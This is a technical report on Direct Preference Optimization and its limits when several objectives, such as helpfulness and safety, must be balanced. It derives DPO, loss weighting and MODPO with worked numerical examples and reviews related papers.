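# Limits of Direct Preference Optimization: Several Objectives and Flawed Preference Pairs

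## How DPO learns from preference pairs

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented the method as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure developers had until then used to turn text predictors into assistants. RLHF trains a separate scoring network, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model against it. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model on the pairs with a single loss function. That loss is derived algebraically from the RLHF objective, so this section explains RLHF first.

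### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. Pre-training on a large body of text makes this distribution resemble what people write, including their errors. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers may want a model to have information about the misconception, but they do not want it to repeat the misconception in half of its answers.

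RLHF usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model's parameters to make those responses more probable by minimising the average of $-\log \pi(y\mid x)$ over the collection. This teaches the model to imitate good answers, but not to rank one passable answer above another.

Comparisons supply the ranking. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt, people pick the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score $r(x,y)$ that fits their picks. Getting from picks to scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under it, the chance of preferring one response is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

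$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. With a reward gap of 0.5, the higher-reward response has a 62 per cent chance, and with a gap of 3 it has a 95 per cent chance. Training the reward model means minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the data, where $y_w$ is the chosen response ($w$ for winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one ($l$ for loser).

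In the last stage the language model learns to write responses that score well, subject to a penalty for drifting from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses sampled from the model being trained. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and $\beta$ controls how strongly divergence is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because without it the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

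This process is laborious. Text consists of discrete tokens, so developers cannot differentiate the objective directly and follow the gradient. They use a reinforcement learning algorithm instead, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), which requires the model to generate new responses throughout training and the reward model to score each one.

### From the reward to the loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the same objective and look for the model that would maximise it if one could pick any probability distribution at all. The answer has a closed form that earlier work had already derived:

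$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

We can show this by writing the reward in terms of $\pi^*$ and substituting it into the objective, which for a single prompt becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

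The optimal model's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(x)$, the normalising constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies the odds of one response over another by $e^{5}$, about 148, when $\beta=0.1$, but by only 1.65 when $\beta=1$.

The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ sums over every response that the model could possibly write. But one can solve it for the reward:

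$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the intractable term cancels:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

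This expresses the chance that people prefer a response purely through the probabilities of two language models. What remains is to put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, where the unknown optimum stood and to fit it to the labels by maximum likelihood. Call $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ the implicit reward of a response, and call the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's the margin, $z$. The DPO loss is then

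$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(z)\big],\qquad z=\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of the score. A small drawback of the cancelling is that implicit rewards from different prompts are not comparable. Comparisons determine rewards only up to an arbitrary constant added to the rewards of all responses to a prompt, and this constant changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal model.

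DPO computes the loss for each pair from the log-probabilities of both responses under the trained model and the reference model, so training doesn't require generating new text. In the original recipe, the reference model generates both responses and people then label them, but Rafailov and colleagues expected most users to use a public dataset generated by some other model. They advise these users to first fine-tune the starting model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch between the model and the data.

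### The gradient, and one pair worked through

Differentiating the loss shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-z)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The bracket on the right raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-z)$ scales this update and equals the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that the rejected response is better. It is near 1 when the rejected response has a much higher implicit reward than the chosen one, and near 0 when it has a much lower one.

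Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training has brought the chosen response's log-ratio to $+2$ and the rejected one's to $-3$. The chosen response is now $e^2\approx7.4$ times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected response is about one twentieth as probable. The implicit rewards are $0.2$ and $-0.3$, so the margin is $z=0.5$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5)=0.474$ and the gradient weight is $\sigma(-0.5)=0.378$. The weight has fallen from 0.5 at the start of training, when the trained and reference models were identical and every pair had $z=0$ and a loss of 0.693. If this pair's label were swapped, the margin would be $-0.5$, the loss 0.974 and the weight 0.622. DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels, which is helpful unless the labels are wrong.

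The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Values of $-1$ and $-6$ would give the same margin, loss and weight as any other pair with a difference of 5, although both responses would then be less probable than before training.

The weight also explains where the margin settles. Suppose many people judge this pair and 62 per cent prefer the first response. The upward pulls (62 per cent of labels, each with weight 0.378) and the downward pulls (38 per cent, each with weight 0.622) balance at $z=0.5$, the reward gap at which the Bradley-Terry model predicts a 62 per cent preference. A pair usually has only one label, however, so no opposing label pulls the margin down, and the loss keeps falling as $z$ grows.

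The weighting mattered in practice. Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline without it, which raised the log-probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones. When asked to summarize a forum post, it wrote the word "when" over and over. On the same task, GPT-4, acting as judge, rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO at its best setting. These experiments are now dated and used models of up to 6 billion parameters, but they suggested that a loss written in a few lines of code could replace the whole reinforcement learning stage.

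### What the equivalence with reinforcement learning assumes

The derivation promises the same model that RLHF would have reached. That promise holds under conditions, some of which real training does not meet.

One assumption behind DPO is the Bradley-Terry model, which the tutorial *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as requiring pairwise choices, no ties, and transitive preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. DPO still converges in such cases. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under the simplifying assumption that chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, the effective reward of a response is the logarithm of how often it appears as chosen relative to how often it appears as rejected. This reward depends on how the dataset was assembled, and the paper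 concludes that DPO and RLHF may produce very different models.

The proof also needs a reference model that gives every response a probability above zero, since re-weighting cannot raise a probability of zero. The step that picks "any probability distribution at all" is more demanding, because a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses and cannot raise one response's probability without changing others.

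Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that, given unlimited data and perfect optimisation, DPO and RLHF reach equally good models if the reward model can represent the true reward and the language model can represent the optimum $\pi^*$. If only the language model falls short, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and strictly better in some cases. If only the reward model falls short, DPO has the same advantage over RLHF.

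*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a toy example in which DPO makes a model worse. Three possible responses have true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so all three are equally likely at the starting value, $\theta=0$. Nearly all the preference pairs compare the first response with the third. People rightly prefer the first, so DPO raises $\theta$, which also lowers the probability of the second response, the best of the three. After training, the average reward is lower than at the start. This happens even with clean labels and unlimited data, because the single parameter ties the responses' probabilities together and few pairs include the second response. The example is weak evidence of how often this happens in a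 network with billions of parameters, but it rules out any general guarantee that DPO raises average reward.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition on the reference model, and this one is open to dispute. It holds that the two methods are equivalent only if RLHF's optimal model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one on every pair. If the reference model in the worked pair had made the rejected response $e^{6}$, or about 400, times as probable as the chosen one, training that shifted the odds by a factor of $e^5$ would still leave the rejected response 2.7 times as probable. The margin would be positive and the loss would have fallen exactly as before.

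That arithmetic is correct and easy to overlook, but it is less clear that it distinguishes DPO from RLHF. The derivation holds whichever response $\pi^*$ makes more probable, and if the true reward gap is 0.5, RLHF's optimum also leaves the rejected response more probable by the same factor. Yang and colleagues grant that RLHF favors the rejected response here, and the equivalence result of Shi and colleagues doesn't depend on which response $\pi^*$ makes more probable. The safer conclusion is that both methods re-weight the reference model, and a modest reward gap may not outweigh that model's strong initial tendency.

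### More than one objective

So far we have considered a single reward, but developers usually want to improve several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and safety. Each quality, with its own labels or scores, is called an objective. The standard way to combine objectives is to multiply each one's reward by an objective weight and add the results, with the weights summing to one. This gives the weighted-sum reward, $r_{\mathbf w}(x,y)=w_1r_1(x,y)+\dots+w_nr_n(x,y)$.

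Suppose a user asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. One response explains in detail and scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety. Another gives a short warning and scores 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety. If the two qualities have equal weight, the short warning wins, 0.60 to 0.55. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, the detailed response wins, 0.69 to 0.52. Which response is better depends on the weights, but a preference pair has only one label, regardless of how many qualities are being judged.

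In RLHF, the weighted sum can be used directly as the reward in the objective, and the closed form above still applies. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this to train a series of models at different weights, for instance 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 on one of two objectives, so that people with different priorities can pick the model that suits them. Judging such a series requires the idea of a Pareto front, which is the set of models that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Here are four imaginary models with scores out of ten.

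| Model | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 9 |
| D | 4 | 4 |

Model D is not on the front because B beats it on both objectives. A, B and C are all on the front, so moving from any one of them to another improves one objective and worsens the other. Researchers compare two training methods by plotting the front each produces and checking whether one lies outside the other.

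Weighted sums can miss part of the front. B scores 5 under any weighting, but at least one of A and C always scores 5.5 or more, so no weighting selects B. Zhou and colleagues define the front more narrowly, as the models that are optimal for some weighted sum, which excludes B. They list their underlying assumption, that human preferences add up linearly, as a limitation of their work.

### Datasets and scoring

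This research often uses the same few public datasets, which differ in how much they record about each response. Anthropic HH (for "helpful and harmless") contains about 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant, each ending in two responses and a single label for the one a human judge preferred. BeaverTails covers prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and has separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. PKU-SafeRLHF, from the same group at Peking University, also has separate helpfulness and safety labels for each pair. UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's scores for four responses per prompt on aspects such as truthfulness and instruction-following. HelpSteer, from Nvidia, has human ratings of individual responses on five attributes, including correctness and verbosity.

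Most studies of DPO score the finished models automatically, using either a reward model or an AI judge, which is a language model that reads two responses and picks the better one. They usually report a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the trained model's response to a baseline's. Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with people's and found that, in comparisons between DPO and PPO summaries, GPT-4 agreed with human judges 67 to 70 per cent of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 65 per cent of the time. However, GPT-4's judgements depended on the wording of its instructions. When told only to pick the better summary, it favoured longer and more repetitive ones than people did, and DPO's win rate was 47 per cent. When the instructions also mentioned conciseness, the win rate rose to 54 per cent, closer to the 58 per cent given by human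 judges.

Such scores can also omit an objective. Rafailov and colleagues trained their dialogue model on Anthropic HH, whose labels mix helpfulness with harmlessness, but they asked GPT-4 only which response was more helpful, so the reported win rates don't measure safety. Zhou and colleagues measured both, but without human evaluation. In one of their experiments, they used two existing reward models to relabel the BeaverTails pairs and then to grade the models trained on those labels. This is a fair test of how well a method optimizes the rewards it is given, but much weaker evidence that people would prefer the result.

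## Why one preference label cannot carry several rewards

Before DPO training begins, someone has to label the better response in each pair. When two objectives matter, that label already reflects a trade-off between them. Suppose response A scores 9 for helpfulness and 4 for safety, while response B scores 6 and 8. With equal weights, B wins 7.0 to 6.5 and is labeled the chosen response. With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, A wins 7.5 to 6.6, and the label has to change. The preferred response changes at a helpfulness weight of 4/7, or about 0.57.

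A developer who moves the weight past that point needs a new label for this pair and a new training run. RLHF also needs a new run, and Zhou and colleagues train a separate model for every weighting under both approaches. But RLHF with one reward model per objective needs no new labels, because the two scores stay the same and only their weighted sum changes. A script can recompute the DPO labels in seconds if the developer kept the scores for A and B, but if people gave only an overall verdict, they have to judge the pairs again.

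*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) also argues that datasets labelled from one combined reward bias learning toward one particular weighting. In its experiments, existing methods that combine the objectives into a single signal all fell short of the Pareto front. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) takes as its ideal a model that maximises helpfulness and safety separately, but it still builds its pairs from responses at the two extremes of a joint reward. The balance between the two objectives is therefore fixed before training starts.

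A single label can also make the model unlearn good qualities of the rejected response. DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected response relative to the chosen one, so if B is chosen, training pushes against A's useful detail along with its unsafe content. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in image generators, where the losing image may well be the more attractive one.

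### The size of a difference

A label records which response won, but not by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm can fully make up for this missing information. In their proof, two candidate models differ on only two prompts, and each model is better on one of them. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt, so their labels are identical. But they disagree about which prompt matters more, so they want different models. Any algorithm that works from the labels alone must give both developers the same model, which is the wrong model for one of them.

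The proof concerns trade-offs between prompts, but similar reasoning applies to two objectives on a single pair. Suppose a detailed response scores 6 points higher than a cautious one on helpfulness and 2 points lower on safety, with weights of 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety. The detailed response then has the higher weighted sum, by 1.2. If it led by only 1 point on helpfulness, the cautious response would have the higher sum, by 0.8. The labels are the same in both cases (detailed for helpfulness, cautious for safety), so even a separate label for each objective does not determine which response should win overall.

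The Bradley-Terry model partly addresses this problem by inferring the size of a reward gap from how often people prefer one response. Whitfill and Slocum object that real datasets usually contain one comparison per pair, which is not enough to estimate that frequency. They also argue that frequency is a poor guide to importance. People prefer an answer without dangerous medical advice about as often as they prefer one without an obvious spelling mistake, which is nearly always, so the model would assign both improvements the same value. Whitfill and Slocum also followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27 per cent of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training had traded off some examples against others without information about which ones mattered.

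*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) examines how bad the result can get. It treats a language model as a fixed set of skills acquired in pre-training, and further training as learning which skill to apply to each prompt. In one example, the model cannot tell three prompts apart, so it must use the same skill on all of them. Here is that example with illustrative numbers filled in.

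| Skill | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Opposite specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Compromise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

The compromise has the highest total value, but it doesn't come first on any prompt, and the specialist wins more comparisons. Earlier work had shown that standard RLHF amounts to counting comparisons in this way. Zhao and colleagues generalize this by proving that, for any pre-trained model and any algorithm that uses only comparisons, some set of values makes the trained model fall short of the best reachable one by a factor that grows at least with the square root of the number of skills. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons collected during training. It is a worst-case result and doesn't establish how often real objectives resemble that case.

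Both theorems apply as much to RLHF as to DPO when the RLHF reward model learns from comparisons. They identify a limit of comparison data, which affects DPO more only because its standard loss accepts no other kind of data.

### Tests and thresholds

Some rewards start out as scores for single responses rather than comparisons. Zhao and colleagues observe that the greatest advances in reasoning and tool use have come from reinforcement learning on outcomes that software can check, as in coding, formal proofs and exams with definite answers. A program that passes 7 of 10 tests already has a usable score, but DPO needs a second program to compare it with. If the second one passes 8 tests, it becomes the chosen response, and the label would be the same if it passed all 10. If every program the model writes for a task passes every test, or every one fails them all, the tests provide no pairs.

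Converting a threshold into preference labels loses even more information. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful response among those scoring at least 7 for safety. In the opening example this rule selects B, and a label can record that. But if two responses score 4 and 5, both break the rule, and a preference pair must still name one of them as chosen. DPO will then favour a response that the developer wanted to exclude. A label also cannot express a limit on the whole model, such as giving harmful answers to no more than 1 per cent of prompts, because no single pair shows whether the model meets it. With reinforcement learning, the developer can raise the weight on safety during training until the model meets the limit.

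### What loss weighting optimises

An obvious fix is to keep a separate label for each objective, compute a DPO loss for each, and train on the weighted sum of the losses. Zhou and colleagues used this method, called loss weighting, as a baseline. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* that datasets with several objectives often use the same prompts and responses for all of them and differ only in the labels. Such data suit loss weighting, and changing the weights requires no relabelling.

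In general, weighting the losses does not have the same effect as weighting the rewards. The derivation below is our own, not a published result, and uses only the definitions from the previous section.

Take the detailed and the cautious response again. Let $d_1$ be the true reward of the detailed response minus that of the cautious one on helpfulness, and let $d_2$ be the same difference on safety. The margin $z$ is the detailed response's implicit reward minus the cautious one's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge who looks only at objective $k$ prefers the detailed response with probability $\sigma(d_k)$. Averaged over many such judgements, the DPO loss for that objective is

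$$\ell_k(z)=-\sigma(d_k)\log\sigma(z)-\big(1-\sigma(d_k)\big)\log\sigma(-z)$$

Its derivative with respect to $z$ is $\sigma(z)-\sigma(d_k)$. Loss weighting adds the two derivatives, each times its weight. Because the weights sum to one, the total is

$$\frac{d}{dz}\big(w_1\ell_1+w_2\ell_2\big)=\sigma(z)-\big(w_1\sigma(d_1)+w_2\sigma(d_2)\big)$$

The loss is lowest where this equals zero, so loss weighting drives the margin to the value at which

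$$\sigma(z)=w_1\,\sigma(d_1)+w_2\,\sigma(d_2)$$

For the weighted-sum reward, the closed-form optimum gives a different answer, because there the margin equals the difference in true reward:

$$z=w_1d_1+w_2d_2$$

Loss weighting averages probabilities, while the weighted-sum method averages rewards. With $d_1=6$, $d_2=-2$ and weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the weighted-sum reward gives $z=2.4-1.2=+1.2$, which favours the detailed response. Loss weighting gives $\sigma(z)=0.4\times0.998+0.6\times0.119=0.471$, so $z\approx-0.12$, which favours the other response. Both methods use the same rewards and weights, and the labels contain no errors beyond the randomness that the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

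| Helpfulness difference $d_1$ | Safety difference $d_2$ | Weights | Margin from weighted-sum reward | Margin from loss weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4, 0.6 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| 6 | −2 | 0.5, 0.5 | +2.0 | +0.23 |
| 6 | −2 | 0.4, 0.6 | +1.2 | −0.12 |
| 60 | −2 | 0.4, 0.6 | +22.8 | −0.11 |

The pattern comes from the shape of the logistic function, which is nearly straight around zero, so the two methods almost agree when the differences are small. The function flattens out for large differences, so a lead of 60 counts for hardly more than a lead of 6. With a weight of 0.4, helpfulness can add at most 0.4 to $\sigma(z)$, and no lead on helpfulness would bring the total above one half in this example. With two objectives at equal weights, the two methods always favour the same response, though the margins can differ a great deal, as the second row shows.

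One can defend loss weighting as a vote, because its margin matches how often the detailed response would win if 40 per cent of judges cared only about helpfulness and 60 per cent only about safety. Some developers may want this, since it stops an extreme score on one objective from overriding the others. But it differs from the weighted-sum reward, and weights chosen for one method will not carry over to the other.

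The calculation assumes many judgements per pair. Most datasets have one label per objective, and on a conflicting pair these labels are opposed. Replacing $\sigma(d_1)$ with 1 and $\sigma(d_2)$ with 0 puts the minimum at $\sigma(z)=w_1$, or $z=\log(w_1/w_2)$. This no longer depends on the true differences, so a helpfulness weight of 0.7 gives a margin of 0.85 whether the detailed response was slightly or vastly more helpful. At equal weights the minimum is at $z=0$, where the odds between the two responses are the same as under the reference model. The pair then gives no information about which response to prefer, and if training on other pairs shifts the margin, this one pulls it back toward zero. Conflicting pairs are common in some datasets, and Li and colleagues count 54 per cent of the pairs in BeaverTails as conflicting.

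The same paper describes the two losses on a conflicting pair as exact negatives of each other, $\mathcal L_1=-\mathcal L_2$. This is wrong, because both losses are negative logarithms of probabilities and are therefore positive. They differ by the margin, $\mathcal L_2=\mathcal L_1+z$. In the pair worked through earlier, with $z=0.5$, they were 0.474 and 0.974. If they were negatives of each other, equal weights would make the total loss zero at every margin, and the pair would have no influence on training. With unequal weights, the total could fall without limit as the margin moved in favour of the objective with the higher weight. The true total loss has its minimum at a finite margin.

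The conflict that Li and colleagues describe is real, because opposite labels on a pair produce gradients that point in opposite directions. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* that on any one pair, every objective's gradient lies along the same line in parameter space, and the objectives differ only in a single number that sets the gradient's sign and length. For opposite labels, the lengths are equal only at a margin of $z=0$, where training starts. At $z=0.5$ they are in the ratio 0.378 to 0.622. Once each gradient is multiplied by its weight, the two cancel only at $z=\log(w_1/w_2)$, and training starts there only if the weights are equal.

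In Zhou and colleagues' BeaverTails experiment, described earlier, loss weighting produced a worse front than their method, MODPO, at both values of $\beta$ they tried. They suggest that learning two objectives at once from noisy labels may hinder training. The different optimum derived above is another possible cause, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### Mixing preferences over a list

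Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, argue that the problem lies in the structure of the preference pair itself. They view a label as a target distribution that puts 100 per cent on the chosen response and nothing on the rejected one. Such a target cannot represent near-ties and ignores any other good responses to the same prompt. They add that when objectives rank responses differently, no single score can reproduce all the rankings, so reducing them to one binary comparison must discard information about the trade-offs.

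Their remedy replaces the pair with a list of $N$ responses. Each objective $k$ has its own target distribution $p^{(k)}$ over the list, and the weights mix these into one. Training then fits the model's implicit rewards to the mixture:

$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_k w_k\,p^{(k)}(y_i\mid x)\Big)\log P_\theta(y_i\mid x)\Big],\qquad P_\theta(y_i\mid x)=\frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_j)}}$$

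This keeps more information than a single label, because the targets can be graded and can cover every response on the list. However, Sun and colleagues show in their appendix that the loss equals a weighted sum of one loss per objective, so the method is loss weighting applied to lists. With only two responses, $P_\theta$ reduces to $\sigma(z)$, and the loss has the minimum derived above.

Averaging probabilities causes the same trouble. Suppose three responses have helpfulness and safety scores of (6, 0), (0, 6) and (4, 4), and each objective's target probabilities are proportional to the exponential of its scores. With weights of one half, the mixture gives 44 per cent to each one-sided response and 12 per cent to the balanced one. Taking the exponential of the weighted-sum reward instead gives the balanced response 58 per cent. A developer who wants responses that are both helpful and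 safe would prefer the weighted sum.

The published loss does not support the further claim that one trained model can serve many weightings. That claim relies on varying the weights at random during training and letting users change them afterwards. The weights affect the target but are not an input to the model, so changing them after training cannot change its output. And since the loss is linear in the weights, drawing them uniformly at random is the same, on average, as fixing them at equal values.

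The method had higher average accuracy than DPO on all four models tested, which ranged from 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models were trained on UltraFeedback and evaluated on six question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | DPO | Listwise with mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.69 | 46.23 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 36.84 | 39.95 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.44 | 63.26 |
| Qwen2 7B | 60.52 | 61.49 |

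Little of this gain seems to come from combining objectives. When Sun and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model on one objective at a time, it scored between 45.53 and 45.78, already about two points above DPO. Mixing all four objectives equally added roughly another half a point. That extra gain depends on a single benchmark of 273 pronoun puzzles, where the mixture answered 11 more questions correctly than the best single objective. On the other five benchmarks combined, the mixture did slightly worse. The benchmarks also measure accuracy, not the balance between objectives, and the paper reports no Pareto front. The results are a reasonable argument for using whole lists of responses, but they provide little evidence about whether mixing preferences solves the multi-objective problem.

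### Graded labels

Much of the case against DPO is really a case against labels that record only a winner, and developers can collect better ones. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and gathered more than 25,000 such judgements. The labellers reported that naming a price took them 6 to 10 per cent longer than picking a winner. The training loss, which they call Cardinal DPO, keeps DPO's implicit reward but replaces the logistic loss with a squared error:

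$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\big[(z-g)^2\big]$$

Here $g$ is the stated value of the improvement. The loss is lowest at $z=g$, so the margin settles at $g$. If a developer sets $g$ to $w_1d_1+w_2d_2$, the margin in the earlier example settles at $+1.2$, which loss weighting did not produce. DPO's implicit reward can therefore represent a weighted sum of rewards. The size of the difference is lost earlier, when it is reduced to a win or a loss.

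The experiments support the idea, with some reservations. In a small test, labellers compared two models that differed on only three prompts, and each training method produced a blend of the two. Cardinal DPO leaned toward the model the labeller preferred in 90 per cent of 401 cases, against 83 per cent for DPO. In a simulation with a 7-billion-parameter model, it reached a 50 per cent higher average reward, but the labels were exact reward differences, which no human labeller could supply. Training on the real prices gave a more modest result. The two methods picked the preferred response about equally often (51.6 and 51.1 per cent), and Cardinal DPO led by 4 points when pairs were weighted by price. It did worse than DPO on differences of style. Both models were weak on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares responses with GPT-4's, where Cardinal DPO won 5.9 per cent of the time and DPO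 won 3.8 per cent.

A score for overall quality contains a fixed trade-off between objectives. Changing that trade-off later requires a separate score for each objective, which UltraFeedback and HelpSteer have but most preference datasets lack.

Jang and colleagues recover a different part of the lost information by telling the model, as an extra input, which objectives each image won, lost or tied on. Training uses every pair in both directions. Given "wins on beauty, loses on matching the prompt", the model learns to favour one image, and given the reverse description it learns to favour the other. A user can then ask for an image that wins on both. In tests on two Stable Diffusion image generators, this method did better when trained only on conflicting pairs than DPO did when trained on a random sample. The trade-off no longer has to be settled when the pairs are labelled, though it remains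 to be seen whether this carries over to language models. The extra input still contains only wins, losses and ties, so it records a lead of 6 points the same way as a lead of 1. MODPO keeps the size of the leads by adding the reward differences on the other objectives to the DPO loss as a margin.

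## Writing several rewards into the DPO loss

Weighting the losses misses the optimum of the weighted-sum reward, but Multi-Objective DPO (MODPO), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, can reach it with a different loss. MODPO uses ordinary preference labels for one objective and reward models for the others. It needs no reinforcement learning, and the published code adds only two lines to the DPO loss.

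### Deriving MODPO

Take two objectives, helpfulness (1) and safety (2). Call $\pi_{\mathbf w}$ the model that maximises their weighted-sum reward under the usual KL penalty. Solving the closed form for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, gives

$$w_1r_1(x,y)+w_2r_2(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathbf w}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Suppose the dataset contains helpfulness labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model these depend only on $r_1$, so the next step is to isolate it:

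$$r_1(x,y)=\frac{1}{w_1}\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathbf w}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)-w_2r_2(x,y)\Big)$$

The chance that a judge finds $y_1$ more helpful than $y_2$ depends on the difference between their helpfulness rewards, from which $\beta\log Z(x)$ again cancels. With $z$ as the margin between the two responses, this leaves

$$P_1(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{w_1}\big(z-w_2\,[r_2(x,y_1)-r_2(x,y_2)]\big)\Big)$$

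Finally, the model in training replaces the unknown optimum, and a reward model $r_\phi$ replaces the true safety reward. Fitting the result to the helpfulness labels gives the MODPO loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{MODPO}}=-\,\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{w_1}\big(z-w_2\,[r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)]\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The margin $z$ measures how strongly the trained model favours the chosen response when all objectives are combined. The subtracted term is the part of $z$ that should come from safety. Zhou and colleagues also call this term a margin, but this report calls it the offset to avoid confusion with $z$. Subtracting the offset leaves $w_1$ times the helpfulness difference, and dividing by $w_1$ gives the difference itself, which the labels measure. With more than two objectives, the offset is the sum of the weighted reward differences for every objective except helpfulness.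 If helpfulness has a weight of 1, the offset is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's.

In the earlier example, the detailed response led by $d_1=6$ on helpfulness and trailed by $d_2=-2$ on safety, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The offset is $0.6\times(-2)=-1.2$. Averaged over many helpfulness judgements, the loss is lowest where

$$\sigma\Big(\frac{z+1.2}{0.4}\Big)=\sigma(6),\qquad\text{so}\qquad z=0.4\times6-1.2=+1.2$$

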